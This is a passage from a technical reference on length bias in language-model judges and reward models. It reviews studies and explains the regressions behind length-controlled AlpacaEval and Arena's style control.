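| RewardBench 2, average | 25% | 25.0% | 27.6% |
| RewardBench 2, factuality | 25% | 36.4% | 46.1% |
| RewardBench 2, mathematics | 25% | 35.0% | 24.4% |

The baseline chose the longer response in about three quarters of the pairs in the first row, and retraining removed this preference. But random guessing would have done as well as the retrained model on those pairs. On RewardBench, the baseline's accuracy in the four categories ranged from 33.4% to 71.8%, and after retraining all four were between 49% and 53%. These results show that the model became less sensitive to length, but there is little evidence that it became more sensitive to content, apart from the gain in factuality, which would make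 sense after training on edits that substitute facts.

The language models trained with the retrained reward models did better than these accuracies suggest. Their average output length fell from 2,048 to about 1,100, while their ordinary win rate against a fixed reference model rose from 28.5% to 30.7% in one case and 32.6% in the other. The length-controlled win rate rose more, from 19.0% to about 36% and 37%. The ordinary win rate is clearer evidence because it isn't adjusted for length. In further tests with two newer models as judges, the ordinary win rates were much lower, but the retrained versions still led by about one percentage point.

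Brevity alone probably does not explain the improvement. A policy trained with a competing debiased reward model also wrote short answers (average length 1,026) but won only 11.3% of its comparisons. The two training setups differed in other ways, so this is weak evidence at best.

### Counting points before and after an edit

An auditor can check most edits by counting the points a response makes. Evaluators of search systems have used a similar method since 2003, counting what they call nuggets. *The Great Nugget Recall* (2025) defines a nugget as a fact that an assessor can judge to be either present in a response or absent from it. The assessor lists the nuggets for a question, then marks which ones each response contains. The paper automates both steps with a language model. *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025) applied the method to pairs of chatbot answers and found that differences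 in nugget scores correlated with people's preferences, which suggests that the counts reflect something readers value.

In the four-version design, the padded answer should contain the same nuggets as the original, and the dense answer should contain the same nuggets as the elaborated one. The nugget list has to cover all four versions, because one made only from the original would miss anything the editor added. False statements need a separate count, because content includes only correct information.

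Counting the points in each version can also correct for an imperfect edit. Suppose padding by 200 words accidentally adds a quarter of a point on average, so the judge with the interaction scores the padded version 0.55 instead of 0.40. The elaborated version has 1.75 more points than this padded version and scores 1.05 higher, so each point is worth 0.6 at that length. Subtracting 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15 from 0.55 recovers the shortcut effect of 0.40. This correction is original to this reference and assumes that the accidental points are worth as much as the planned ones.

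Simple rules can remove some failed edits with little computation. *DynaCF* (2026) rejects an edit that is empty, identical to the original or too different from it in wording. For structured subjects, the edit must also keep every number from the original. If no edit passes, the method leaves that training example unchanged. Such rules catch missing numbers, but they miss a deleted "not" or a new claim that contains no numbers.

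### Reversing the edit and asking people

The auditor can also check the edit by reversing it, which means having the padded answer shortened to its original length and comparing its score with the original's. If the scores differ, the editing changed something besides length. When Reber and colleagues had responses rewritten twice, to change their sentiment and then restore it, the whole distribution of rewards shifted.

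For length, passing this check is weak evidence. If padding added a point and shortening removed it, the final answer would match the original in content and score, even though the padded version differed in content. The auditor therefore also has to count the points in the padded version.

People can judge edits directly, but they do not always agree. For *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025), three researchers reviewed highlighted edits to papers and judged whether each one affected the soundness of the argument, was plausible and was minimal. They disagreed on 40% of the edits to conclusions and 33% of those to findings, partly because it can be unclear whether inserting a word such as "significant" makes a statistical claim. Padding is likely to cause similar disputes over whether a hedge or a restatement adds anything new.

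A small human sample can also show whether an automated checker is reliable. In *Can We Trust LLM's Logic?* (2026), one author and a language model each judged the same 50 edited reasoning steps. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.81 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A sample this small can reveal common faults but may miss rare ones. If a reviewer finds no bad edits among 50, the true rate could still be as high as about 6% at the 95% confidence level.

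### Using a checker that does not share the judge's bias

When a language model checks the edits, it may make the same mistakes as the evaluator. Suppose the evaluator wrongly counts repetition as a new point in 40 of 100 padded answers and raises their log-odds by 1.0, while the other 60 gain nothing. The average shortcut effect is 0.4. A checker that makes the same mistake would classify those 40 edits as adding content and discard them, so the auditor would measure an effect of 0 from the remaining 60. A checker that discarded 40 edits at random would leave the estimate at about 0.4.

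Switching to a model from another provider does not guarantee independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors when they come from the same developer, but also when they are more accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) similarly found that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable.

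Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the problem in judges that compare pairs of responses. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each right more than 90% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. All three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. The correlation between a leading model and a smaller open-weight one was only 0.07. The judges were choosing the better response, so these figures may not apply to counting points.

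A smaller model may therefore be a useful second checker, but the open-weight models in that study were right only about two thirds of the time. Using a second model from the same provider is a weaker precaution. In *RewardExplainer* (2026), GPT-5-mini both wrote the edits and graded them, with GPT-4.1-mini as the second grader.

Narrow questions should also help. A checker asked whether a response states that salt lowers the freezing point of water is less likely to be swayed by how thorough the response seems than one asked whether two responses are equally informative. The checker should see one response at a time, without the evaluator's score.

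Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find errors that several judges share. To do this for edited responses, the auditor can have people count the points in a sample of each version and compare their counts with the checker's. An error that is the same in all four versions cancels when the auditor takes differences. But if the checker counts 0.3 extra points in padded answers where people count 0.1, it is treating some of the padding as content, and the auditor should use the human figure to correct the shortcut estimate.

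## Evidence on how much of the length effect runs through content

Measuring how much of the length effect runs through content requires the same evaluator to score the original, padded, dense and elaborated versions of each answer. Most published experiments compare only two of these versions, so they measure one causal path or a mixture of both.

### Asking the writer for more or less detail

In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues asked three models to answer the 805 AlpacaEval instructions both concisely, giving only the most crucial points, and in detail, covering all relevant aspects. GPT-4 judged these answers against its own ordinary answers. Dubois and colleagues had already shown that such requests change the win rate a great deal. Hu and colleagues also had 25 people who work with language models judge the same answers.

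| Writer | GPT-4's verdicts, concise → detailed | Change | People's verdicts, concise → detailed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 16.0% → 65.8% | 49.9 | 10.8% → 61.6% | 50.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 11.1% → 50.8% | 39.7 | 5.7% → 46.1% | 40.5 |
| Qwen1.5 72B | 13.2% → 42.7% | 29.5 | 9.2% → 45.5% | 36.3 |

GPT-4 responded to the request for detail about as strongly as people did, but less strongly than people when Qwen wrote the answers. If people's preferences measure actual quality, the judge's total response to these requests was about right or slightly too small. But a matching total does not show how much of the effect ran through content, as with the mixed evaluator in the salt example.

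Hu and colleagues also scored GPT-4's concise, ordinary and detailed answers with ten reward models, and all ten scored the detailed answers highest and the concise ones lowest. They call this length bias, but they treat the same ordering from the GPT-4 judge as evidence that information makes an answer better. The data cannot support one reading over the other, because asking for detail changes both length and content.

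The *evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning* ran a similar experiment but scored responses with a rubric instead of open preference. The share of rubric points rose by an average of 0.058 for every 1,000 additional characters, with slopes from 0.042 to 0.079 depending on the model and the type of case. This is also a total effect, but the scoring leaves less room for a shortcut. The grader, the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, decides separately whether a response meets each criterion, and it agreed with the majority of three physicians on 94.5% of 1,296 such decisions. Most of the additional points were therefore probably for content that the longer responses contained.

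The agreement figure does not prove this, because it comes from one model's answers and pools short and long ones. A grader that became more lenient as responses got longer could still reach 94.5% agreement. Comparing its errors on concise and detailed responses would test for this bias.

Subtracting the length slope from every model's score left the ranking on real laboratory cases unchanged, but on standardized cases Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro lost second place to Kimi-K3. The subtraction may have removed some of the credit that Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro earned for content.

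### What conditional entropy counts

To explain why detailed answers win, Hu and colleagues split quality into two parts:

quality ∝ desirability + information mass

Desirability is the probability that a judge accepts the response, regardless of its length, and covers correctness, consistency and toxicity. Information mass is the amount of information in the response. They measure it by conditional entropy, which is roughly how much the response contains that can't be predicted from the instruction. They conclude that length affects the win rate mainly through information mass.

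Their evidence is that entropy rises with word count and that answers with more entropy win more often. A judge that only counted words would produce the same pattern. The formula also adds a probability to an entropy without putting them on a common scale, so it cannot show how much of the effect comes from each.

One of their conditions does separate length from information. They pasted GPT-4's answer three times in a row, tripling its length without adding information. As a judge, GPT-4 preferred the single copy more often than not, so its shortcut effect for this kind of padding was negative. Llama 3 70B behaved similarly, but the smaller Llama 3 8B gave the tripled answers a much higher win rate. Zheng and colleagues had found the same divide between judges with repeated lists.

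*BabelJudge* (2026), which tests judges in several languages, likewise appends repeated sentences and counts any preference for the padded version as verbosity bias. But verbatim repetition is easy to notice, so a judge that passes this test may still prefer answers with less obvious padding.

In another condition, the prompt asked for trivial information, unrelated details and tangential anecdotes. These "verbose" answers also won far less than half the time, but the researchers kept their entropy close to that of ordinary answers. Entropy normally rises with length, so the verbose answers may not have been much longer, and irrelevant material may have replaced relevant points. The low win rate would then reflect lost content more than added words.

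The same condition shows a problem with entropy as a measure of useful content. Biased, illogical and toxic answers all had about as much entropy as ordinary ones. Repetition rightly doesn't raise entropy, but an anecdote or a false claim does, just as a relevant fact would.

Entropy and win rate can also move in opposite directions. For AdapAlpaca, a benchmark that compares answers of similar length, GPT-4 wrote answers in five word-count ranges, and the GPT-4 judge compared them with GPT-4's ordinary answers.

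| Average words | Entropy | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 146 | 364 | 20.7% |
| 355 | 414 | 47.3% |
| 541 | 435 | 62.6% |
| 708 | 447 | 71.2% |
| 913 | 456 | 67.0% |

Hu and colleagues attribute the fall in the last row to lower desirability, such as poorer consistency. They may be right, but they infer the lower desirability from the win rate itself, so the formula could fit any result.

Judges can give credit for information even when it is wrong. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, GPT-4o first picked the more informative of two answers about an image it could not see. It then judged the pairs with the image, and agreed with people 85.3% of the time when they had preferred the more informative answer but 26.3% of the time when they had preferred the less informative one. This gap of 59.0 points shrank to 44.6 among pairs of nearly equal length. Across four judges and two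 benchmarks, the gap for such pairs ranged from 26.0 to 45.5 points.

Length cannot explain a gap between answers of the same length. These judges gave too much weight to apparent information, some of which contradicted the image. An analysis that used entropy as the mediator would count credit for false details as part of the valid path, even though false details are not content. The problem may be smaller for text-only questions, where the judge does not have to check an image.

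### Edited answers and human majorities

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared people's and evaluators' judgments of the same edited pairs. GPT-4o answered 100 questions from the public comparison site Chatbot Arena, then rewrote each answer twice by the RATE method, first lengthening it and then shortening the result. Three people compared the two rewrites of each answer, and the majority preferred the longer one in 33.7% of pairs. Four reward models preferred the longer one in 60.1% of pairs on average.

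The study's other main figures are averages over five features (length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness), so none is an estimate for length alone. The evaluators' preferences conflicted with the human majority's in 39.4% of comparisons. The correlation between a feature and preference averaged +0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people.

GPT-4o had to make each answer longer and change nothing else, so the edits are meant to target the shortcut. In the published example, however, the edit also adds content. The short answer says that exercise improves heart health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress, and the long one adds jogging and cycling, a minimum of 30 minutes a day, resistance training and the hormone cortisol. The 60.1% therefore probably includes some credit for content.

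The comparison with people is still useful because they saw the same additional details. If readers had found those details valuable, the human figure would have risen too. The gap of 26 points is evidence that the reward models overvalued the longer versions, but it does not show whether they scored the extra words themselves too highly or details that readers did not need.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then retrained the reward models on 1,000 new pairs. Each pair kept the winner of an earlier comparison as the preferred response and replaced the loser with a version that GPT-4o had lengthened. The preference for longer answers fell by 15.2 percentage points, to about 45%, and average accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed. But disagreement with human majorities about length fell by only 3.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 17.8 to a rise of 11.0.

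A calculation made for this reference assumes that every changed verdict went from the longer answer to the shorter one. Under that assumption, 9.3% of pairs moved toward the human majority and 5.9% moved away from it. People favored the shorter answer in two thirds of pairs, so switching randomly chosen verdicts from the longer answer to the shorter one would probably have done about as well. The retrained models favored longer answers less, but there is little sign that they had become better at identifying when the longer answer was better.

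### Longer answers under a rubric

In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) studied answers to 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 each wrote answers at three levels of reasoning effort, and the same six configurations graded every answer three times using the available scoring guidance. Longer answers to the same question tended to score higher, with a median rank correlation between length and score of 0.60 to 0.74, depending on the judge.

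Lin argues that a comparison between writers rules out a reward for length itself. Sonnet's answers averaged about 520 characters and Luna's about 230, but their mean scores were 0.875 and 0.868 of full marks. Luna's mean score also rose from 0.790 at low effort to 0.934 at high effort with almost no change in length. If Lin is right, longer answers to the same question score higher because they meet more of the rubric's criteria.

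That explanation is plausible, but equal means do not establish it. The writer affects both length and content, as on a leaderboard. A bonus of 0.02 per 100 characters would raise Sonnet's mean by about 0.06 relative to the other, and slightly weaker content could cancel nearly all of that advantage. Luna's scores varied by more than twice that amount between effort levels, so a difference of 0.05 from content would not be surprising. The median correlation and the mean score also weight questions differently. In the mean, large losses for long answers on a few questions can offset small gains on most of the others. Giving the same judges padded copies of the answers would test the explanation directly.

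The study shows how much the scoring standard constrains judges. On 12 of the questions, Lin removed the rubric's criteria but kept the official answer where one existed, and agreement among judges barely changed (0.880 before and 0.888 after, where 1 means the judges are interchangeable). Removing the official answer too lowered agreement to 0.628 and raised scores by 0.074 of full marks. Repeating the length comparison without official answers would show whether those answers also keep judges from using length as a shortcut.

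### Reversing which answer is longer

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) manipulated length in comparisons made by practicing lawyers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote answers to 30 legal tasks under prompts that asked for excellent, good or intermediate work. In direct comparisons, the lawyers chose the answer from the higher level 66.9% of the time. The higher-level answer was also longer in 99.3% of the comparisons, so the preference could have come from either the level or the length.

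To separate length from quality, the researchers kept each excellent answer and had the model write a new competing answer at the lower quality level, with a word target that reversed the length gap. If the excellent answer had 1,000 words and the old competing answer had 600, the target for the new one was 1,400. Twelve of the original lawyers made 300 of these comparisons. The excellent answer's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

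Yang and colleagues interpret the fall with a simple model. Let L be the advantage in percentage points from being the longer answer and Q the advantage from everything else:

50 + Q + L = 70.3

50 + Q − L = 43.7

This gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0, so about two thirds of the original 20.3-point advantage is associated with length. The same calculation in log-odds, done as a check for this reference, gives almost the same share (65%). The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 6% to 57% for the share not associated with length.

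L, the fall in the win rate, is a total effect of the longer target, so it does not measure the size of the shortcut. The model wrote each new rival from scratch, and with 1,400 words to fill it probably included more analysis than it had in 600. L may also include the effects of other changes from the rewriting. The researchers acknowledge that their decomposition "does not identify length bias separately from substantive quality". The design lacks a comparison with the old rival padded to 1,400 words. If the excellent answer still won 70.3% of the time against that version, padding alone would have no effect. A fall to 43.7% would mean that padding was enough to produce the whole change.

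In the original comparisons, the lawyers chose the higher-level answer in 64.0% of pairs with the smallest differences in length (up to 337 words) and in 65.7% of pairs with the largest (more than 960). If they had given steady credit for each additional word or point, this share would have risen clearly. The lawyers may have responded more to which answer was longer than to how much longer it was, although tasks with large gaps could also differ in other ways.

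### People as the yardstick

When people serve as the standard for an evaluator, the comparison hides any bias the two share. Suppose readers give padding an undeserved bonus of 0.3 in log-odds and a judge gives it 0.5. The comparison shows an excess of only 0.2, and a judge with a bonus of 0.3 would seem to have no shortcut. The study of image questions uses this standard, counting the human choice as correct in every pair.

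Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?*, found that text length also affected the scores that highly trained raters gave essays, even after accounting for the writers' language proficiency. Some of that credit may be deserved, because equally proficient writers can differ in how much they have to say. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* took a median of 1.9 minutes per direct comparison, compared with 4.7 minutes to score one answer with a rubric. Yang and colleagues suggest that this speed may partly reflect mental shortcuts, such as favoring the longer output.

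People also disagree with one another about length. In the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues, 89 of the 100 length pairs had a clear majority, and the published agreement rate implies that only 14 of those were unanimous. Three people choosing at random between two answers would be unanimous in 25% of pairs, or somewhat fewer if they could also call a tie. The overall preference for shorter answers is too large to be likely by chance, but the majority verdict on a single pair is not very reliable. This noise limits how closely any evaluator can match the human majority, and it may partly explain why retraining improved agreement so little.

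### Why the results differ

| Comparison | What changed | How it was scored | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, concise and detailed answers | Length and content | Open preference | Total effect |
| Hu and colleagues, tripled answers | Length | Open preference | Shortcut for verbatim repetition |
| Clinical benchmark | Length and content | Rubric | Total effect |
| Bharadwaj and colleagues | Length and some content | Open preference | Shortcut mixed with some elaboration |
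| Lin | Writer, length and content | Rubric | Neither route separately |
| Yang and colleagues | Length and probably content | Lawyers' open preference | Total effect on people |

The kind of edit explains why people seem to like length in one study and dislike it in another. They preferred answers that GPT-4 wrote to cover a question fully, but not finished answers that GPT-4o had lengthened. GPT-4 as a judge also favored detailed answers and marked down answers tripled in length. These preferences are consistent if the detailed answers had more useful content and the lengthening added little.

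The length effect also depends on the scoring method. When the lawyers in *JudgmentBench* used rubrics, they scored the higher-level answer above the lower one in only 54.2% of pairs, compared with 66.9% in direct comparisons. Since the higher-level answer was almost always longer, the rubrics reduced the advantage of longer answers. They may have removed a shortcut or missed real differences in quality. When GPT-5.4 also graded the answers, it gave higher-level answers more points for meeting criteria, but deductions for faults such as invented or irrelevant material offset the gain. A longer answer has more room for mistakes as well as for correct points, and a judge comparing answers directly may miss the mistakes.

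Subject matter could also explain why reward models from the Skywork series responded differently to length in two experiments. Three of the newer reward models that Fein and colleagues tested were Skywork models, and they became less accurate when correct mathematics solutions were longer. Two of the four reward models that favored longer answers to Chatbot Arena questions were also Skywork models. The additional text could include explanation in both experiments, but the first compared correct mathematics solutions with wrong ones, while the second compared answers to everyday questions with shorter versions of the same answers.

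Judges respond differently to the same edits. Of the five judges Soumik tested, three clearly favored expanded answers and Claude Sonnet 4 did not, but all four usually chose a complete answer over a truncated one. Testing only truncated answers would have shown little difference among these four.

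## What length-controlled win rates remove

A length-controlled win rate adjusts a judge's verdicts afterward by predicting the result for answers of equal length, without changing the responses or the judge. This removes the effect of the judge's bias toward length, but it also removes credit for any content the writer included only because the answer was longer. The corrected win rate can therefore fall much further than the judge's bias justifies.

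### The regression behind length-controlled AlpacaEval

Dubois and colleagues built the metric for AlpacaEval in 2024. They wanted to know what the judge would prefer "if the model's and baseline's output had the same length", and they fitted a logistic regression with three terms:

```
log-odds that the judge prefers model m to baseline b on instruction x
  =  (θ_m − θ_b)                                            model
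  +  φ_m × tanh(length gap / standard deviation of gap)     length
  +  (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x                                      instruction
```

The model term is the difference in general strength between the two models, and it is the same for all 805 instructions.

In the length term, the gap is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's answer to the same instruction. The tanh function is an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1, so additional length counts for less once the gap is large. A gap of one standard deviation gives 0.76, and a gap of two gives 0.96. The coefficient φ_m sets how strongly length matters for this model.

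In the instruction term, γ_x is the difficulty of the instruction for the baseline, which might, for example, be much better at coding than at other tasks. The difference ψ_m − ψ_b is how strongly the model's results depend on that difficulty. Dubois and colleagues include the term to make the other estimates more precise.

Swapping the two models reverses the sign of every term, so their win rates still add up to 100%, and the baseline still scores 50% against itself.

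The researchers first estimate the difficulty of each instruction with a joint regression over more than 120 models, fixing ψ_m − ψ_b at 1. They then hold those difficulties fixed and estimate θ, φ and ψ separately for each model, so adding a new model doesn't change the published scores of the others. A penalty on large coefficients limits overfitting. To get the length-controlled win rate, they set the length term to zero, convert the remaining log-odds for each instruction into a probability, and average the 805 probabilities.

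The regression fits a separate length coefficient, φ, for each model, so φ is estimated by comparing that model's answers with each other. It is positive if the model wins more often on instructions where its answer is longer relative to the baseline's. The regression has no variable for the content of the answers.

### Confounder, spurious correlate or mediator

Dubois and colleagues call length a confounder, a spurious correlate and an undesirable mediator, but each term implies a different correction. A confounder would have to influence which model wrote the answer, and length cannot do that. "Spurious correlate" fits the judge's use of length as a shortcut, but not the credit it gives for the additional points in a longer answer. "Mediator" fits the leaderboard's diagram, in which the model determines the length and the length affects the verdict.

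The length-controlled method separates a direct effect of the model, which it treats as a measure of quality, from indirect effects through length. Its regression is based on methods for estimating a controlled direct effect. The mediator is the difference in length between the model's output and the baseline's, and the method sets it to zero on every instruction. The result is also a natural direct effect, because the baseline compared with itself would have a length difference of zero, apart from random variation between its runs.

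This division has no separate place for the path from the model through length to content.

### What is left of a new model's lead

The following calculation, made for this reference, extends the worked example without the interaction. The judge adds 0.4 to the log-odds per extra point and 0.2 per extra 100 words. The baseline and a new model both make one more point for every 100 words they add. The new model writes 200 more words than the baseline, and it also makes one further point that it would have made at any length. It therefore leads by three points and 200 words:

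0.4 × 3 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.6, a win probability of 83%

Removing only the shortcut lowers the log-odds of a win from 1.6 to 1.2, which is a win rate of 77%. Setting the lengths equal also removes the two points that came with the extra words. Only the one further point remains, and its 0.4 gives a win rate of 60%.

The 60% is the right answer to the question about equal length. But removing length bias explains at most part of the fall from 83% to 60%, because 0.8 of the 1.2 lost in log-odds was credit for points.

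The regression arrives at the same figure. Suppose the gap varies between instructions, and let D be its size in hundreds of words. The new model then makes D + 1 extra points. Leaving out the tanh for simplicity,

log-odds = 0.4 × (D + 1) + 0.2 × D = 0.4 + 0.6 × D

A regression on length alone gives a coefficient of 0.6, but the direct effect of length is only 0.2. The other 0.4 comes through the valid path. Setting D to zero removes the valid effect along with the direct one.

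An analyst could remove only the shortcut by counting the points in every answer and adding the difference in points to the regression. The length coefficient would then be 0.2 per 100 words, and setting only the length term to zero would give log-odds of 1.2. The regression can separate length from points only if the points vary among answers with the same length gap. Counting errors would also shift some of the effect of points back into the length coefficient. Alternatively, the analyst could estimate the 0.2 by padding a sample of answers, then multiply it by the length gap and subtract the result from the raw log-odds.

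### When prompt difficulty distorts the coefficient

Even when the question is about equal length, the length coefficient can be wrong if a property of the prompts affects both the length gap and the new model's advantage. Suppose half the prompts are hard and half easy, and the new model writes 300 more words than the baseline on the hard ones and 100 more on the easy ones. It still makes one extra point on average, but the extra points may all be on one kind of prompt.

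| Further points on hard and easy prompts | Log-odds on hard and easy prompts | Length coefficient | Predicted win rate at equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 2.2 and 1.0 | 0.6 | 60% |
| 2 and 0 | 2.6 and 0.6 | 1.0 | 40% |
| 0 and 2 | 1.8 and 1.4 | 0.2 | 77% |

The correct win rate at equal length is about 60% in every row. In the second row, a regression without an instruction term attributes the model's skill at hard prompts to length and predicts that the better model would lose. In the third row, the coefficient equals the true value of words only because two errors cancel.

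The instruction term can correct this if lengths also vary among equally hard prompts. But all the models share a single difficulty score for each instruction. A model that specializes in programming may write unusually long and good answers to programming questions that are no harder than others for most models. The shared score would not capture this, so φ would absorb some of the specialist's skill.

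### Requests for detail and truncated answers

Dubois and colleagues first checked how far length control dampens the effect of asking for concise or detailed answers. The table gives their 2024 results, with changes in percentage points:

| Model | Raw win rate, concise → detailed | Change | Length-controlled, concise → detailed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% → 64.3% | 41.4 | 41.9% → 51.6% | 9.7 |
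| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% → 23.2% | 13.8 | 21.6% → 33.8% | 12.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% → 24.4% | 15.2 | 18.2% → 30.3% | 12.1 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% → 24.6% | 10.9 | 23.0% → 23.2% | 0.2 |

With length control, the standard deviation of a model's win rate across prompts, relative to the win rate itself, fell from about 25% to 10% across the tested models. Developers therefore gain much less by asking a model for detail, though GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 still scored 12 points higher with the detailed prompt than with the concise one.

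The test cannot show whether the removed credit was deserved. Asking the example's baseline for 200 more words would raise its log-odds by 1.2 in the raw comparison and leave them unchanged at equal length. The equal-length result would be just as stable if the judge had no shortcut and the whole 1.2 rise came from better answers.

The same ambiguity affects the leaderboard changes. Proprietary models, which often wrote shorter answers, gained most. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 climbed 20 places, while several open models trained on preferences fell. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with the idea that developers of open models exploited the judge's length bias. But some of the longer answers may also have contained more information.

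Their second test was an attack on the metric. A developer cuts most answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that are much better than the baseline's and about as long. The short answers lose, so the regression finds a strong link between shortness and losing, and predicts that the model would win far more often at equal length. With GPT-4's answers cut this way, the raw win rate was 3.7%, while the length-controlled rate was 25.9% without a penalty on φ and 12.2% with it. The penalty makes the regression attribute poor results to the model term first.

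The attack works because the regression has no content variable. Truncating an answer removes content, but the regression attributes the resulting drop in preference to length. Setting the length term to zero then credits the model for content that its answers lack. The penalty reduces this error, but the final win rate is still more than three times the raw one.

### What agreement with Chatbot Arena can prove

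Length control also brought AlpacaEval's ranking closer to that of Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote between answers from two anonymous models. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings rose from 0.94 to 0.98 over 38 models. The p-value was 0.07, so an improvement this large would be unlikely but possible by chance alone.

Arena's voters seem to favor longer answers too. LMSYS analyzed their votes in *Does style matter?* (2024) and found that length had a larger coefficient than any formatting feature. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, on a separate leaderboard based on users' votes, also describes a strong preference for length and formatting. Both findings come from ordinary votes, so they mix credit for the content of longer answers with any credit for length itself.

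As a rough calculation, suppose the judge and the voters differ only in the credit they give for 100 extra words, which is 0.6 for the judge and v for the voters. The raw metric then gives 0.6 − v too much credit per 100 words, and a metric with no credit for length gives v too little. Removing the credit brings the ranking closer to the voters' whenever v is less than 0.3. The rise in correlation from 0.94 to 0.98 is therefore some evidence that the judge responded to length more than twice as strongly as the voters did. It is compatible with voters who give no credit for length and with voters who give a fair amount.

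Agreement with Arena's voters would not show that longer answers deserved the credit voters gave them for length. Dubois and colleagues call Arena a "silver standard" and acknowledge that its voters may focus on surface features. Switching to Arena's style-controlled ranking would not help much, because that ranking relies on a similar regression. Two metrics can agree closely even if both remove credit for content along with the shortcut.

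### Stratified, normalized and matched comparisons

Dubois and colleagues compared their metric with two alternatives that other people had proposed.

| Metric | Points gained by truncation | Correlation with Arena | Variation between verbosity prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 0 | 0.94 | 26% |
| Length-controlled | 8.5 | 0.98 | 10% |
| Length-balanced | 40.8 | 0.95 | 15% |
| Length-normalized | 3.6 | 0.96 | 15% |

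The length-balanced win rate is a stratified comparison that gives equal weight to the win rate among answers longer than the baseline's and the win rate among shorter ones. It approximates the equal-length result only if the length gaps in the two groups are similar in size. Suppose the new model from the example writes 250 more words on five prompts out of six and 50 fewer on the sixth, which still averages 200 more. It wins 87% of the first group and 52% of the second, so its length-balanced win rate is 70%, compared with the 60% it would get at equal length. The 70% still includes some of the shortcut and some of the credit for extra points.

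Equal weighting also explains why truncation is so effective at gaming this metric. A few good, slightly longer answers can form one group and count for half the score, no matter how many truncated answers are in the other group.

The length-normalized win rate divides the raw win rate by a function of the average length gap, but it does not estimate the effect of any path. The function applies the same length penalty whether or not the judge uses length as a shortcut, so a model that wins with longer answers because they contain more points loses credit even under a judge that rewards only content. A fixed penalty could still be reasonable if it reflected the time longer answers take to read, but then that should be the reason for choosing it.

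AdapAlpaca, the benchmark from *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, controls for length by matching answers instead of using a regression. It compares each answer with a GPT-4 reference answer from the same 200-word range, so the judge reads two answers of roughly equal length, though answers of 210 and 390 words count as a match. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that writing to a set length may also change an answer's quality.

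People judged both kinds of comparison, which is a more direct test than a correlation with Arena. The third row comes from prompting GPT-4 for detailed, relevant and logical answers.

| GPT-4's answers | People, ordinary reference | Length-controlled win rate | People, matched reference | GPT-4 judge, matched reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 35.2% | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 54.1% | 56.0% | 55.4% |
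| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 49.4% | 58.9% | 57.8% |

Hu and colleagues treat the average gap of 16 points between the first two columns as a fault of length control. But the human voters were comparing answers of different lengths, while the length-controlled rate predicts the result for equal lengths. Their votes on length-matched answers are a fairer standard, and the length-controlled rate differs from those by about 6 points on average. The error in the last row is still large, since the regression estimated no advantage at equal length for answers that people preferred 58.9% of the time.

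Matching and regression also equalize length at different values. The regression sets the new model's length to the baseline's, while AdapAlpaca lengthens or shortens the baseline's answer to match the new model's. For the judge without the interaction, both leave a lead of 0.4. If the judge also adds 0.1 per extra point per extra 100 words, the lead is 0.4 at the baseline's length but 0.6 at the new model's, because the new model's one extra point counts for more in a longer answer. The direct effect implied by AdapAlpaca therefore includes part of the interaction, while the one implied by length-controlled AlpacaEval excludes it.

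Hu and colleagues used AdapAlpaca to study direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. This training lengthened the answers of three TÜLU 2 models by about 80 words. It raised their win rates by 4.7 to 8.3 points on AlpacaEval and by 3.2 to 7.0 points on AdapAlpaca. On a log-odds scale, calculated for this reference, length matching removed between a third and a half of the gain. The removed part includes the effect of any useful content in the extra words. It is therefore an upper limit on what the models gained from the length shortcut only if matching worked as intended and the judge valued that content.

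### Arena's style control

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, corrects people's votes in a similar way. LMSYS, which ran the site in 2024, added four features to the Bradley-Terry regression that produces the ranking: length and the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. For length, the feature is a normalized version of

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

The division gives a 20-token gap more weight between short answers than between long ones. Answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33 on this scale, while answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02.

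Length had a coefficient of 0.249, and the next largest was 0.031, for lists. With all four controls, GPT-4o mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Controlling for formatting alone moved Claude 3 Opus to 8th, while controlling for length alone moved it only to 14th. The size of a model's correction depends on both the coefficient and how unusual the model's style is. When the regression omits length, the coefficient for lists rises to 0.111 because formatting then captures part of the effect of length.

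Unlike AlpacaEval, Arena fits one length coefficient for all models. The consequences are clearest for two hypothetical models that each write 200 more words than a baseline. One makes a point per extra 100 words, and the other only pads. With the judge from the worked example, their log-odds rise by 0.6 and 0.2 per 100 words, and a shared coefficient fitted to equal amounts of data from both would be about 0.4. (This calculation, also made for this reference, uses plain word counts.)

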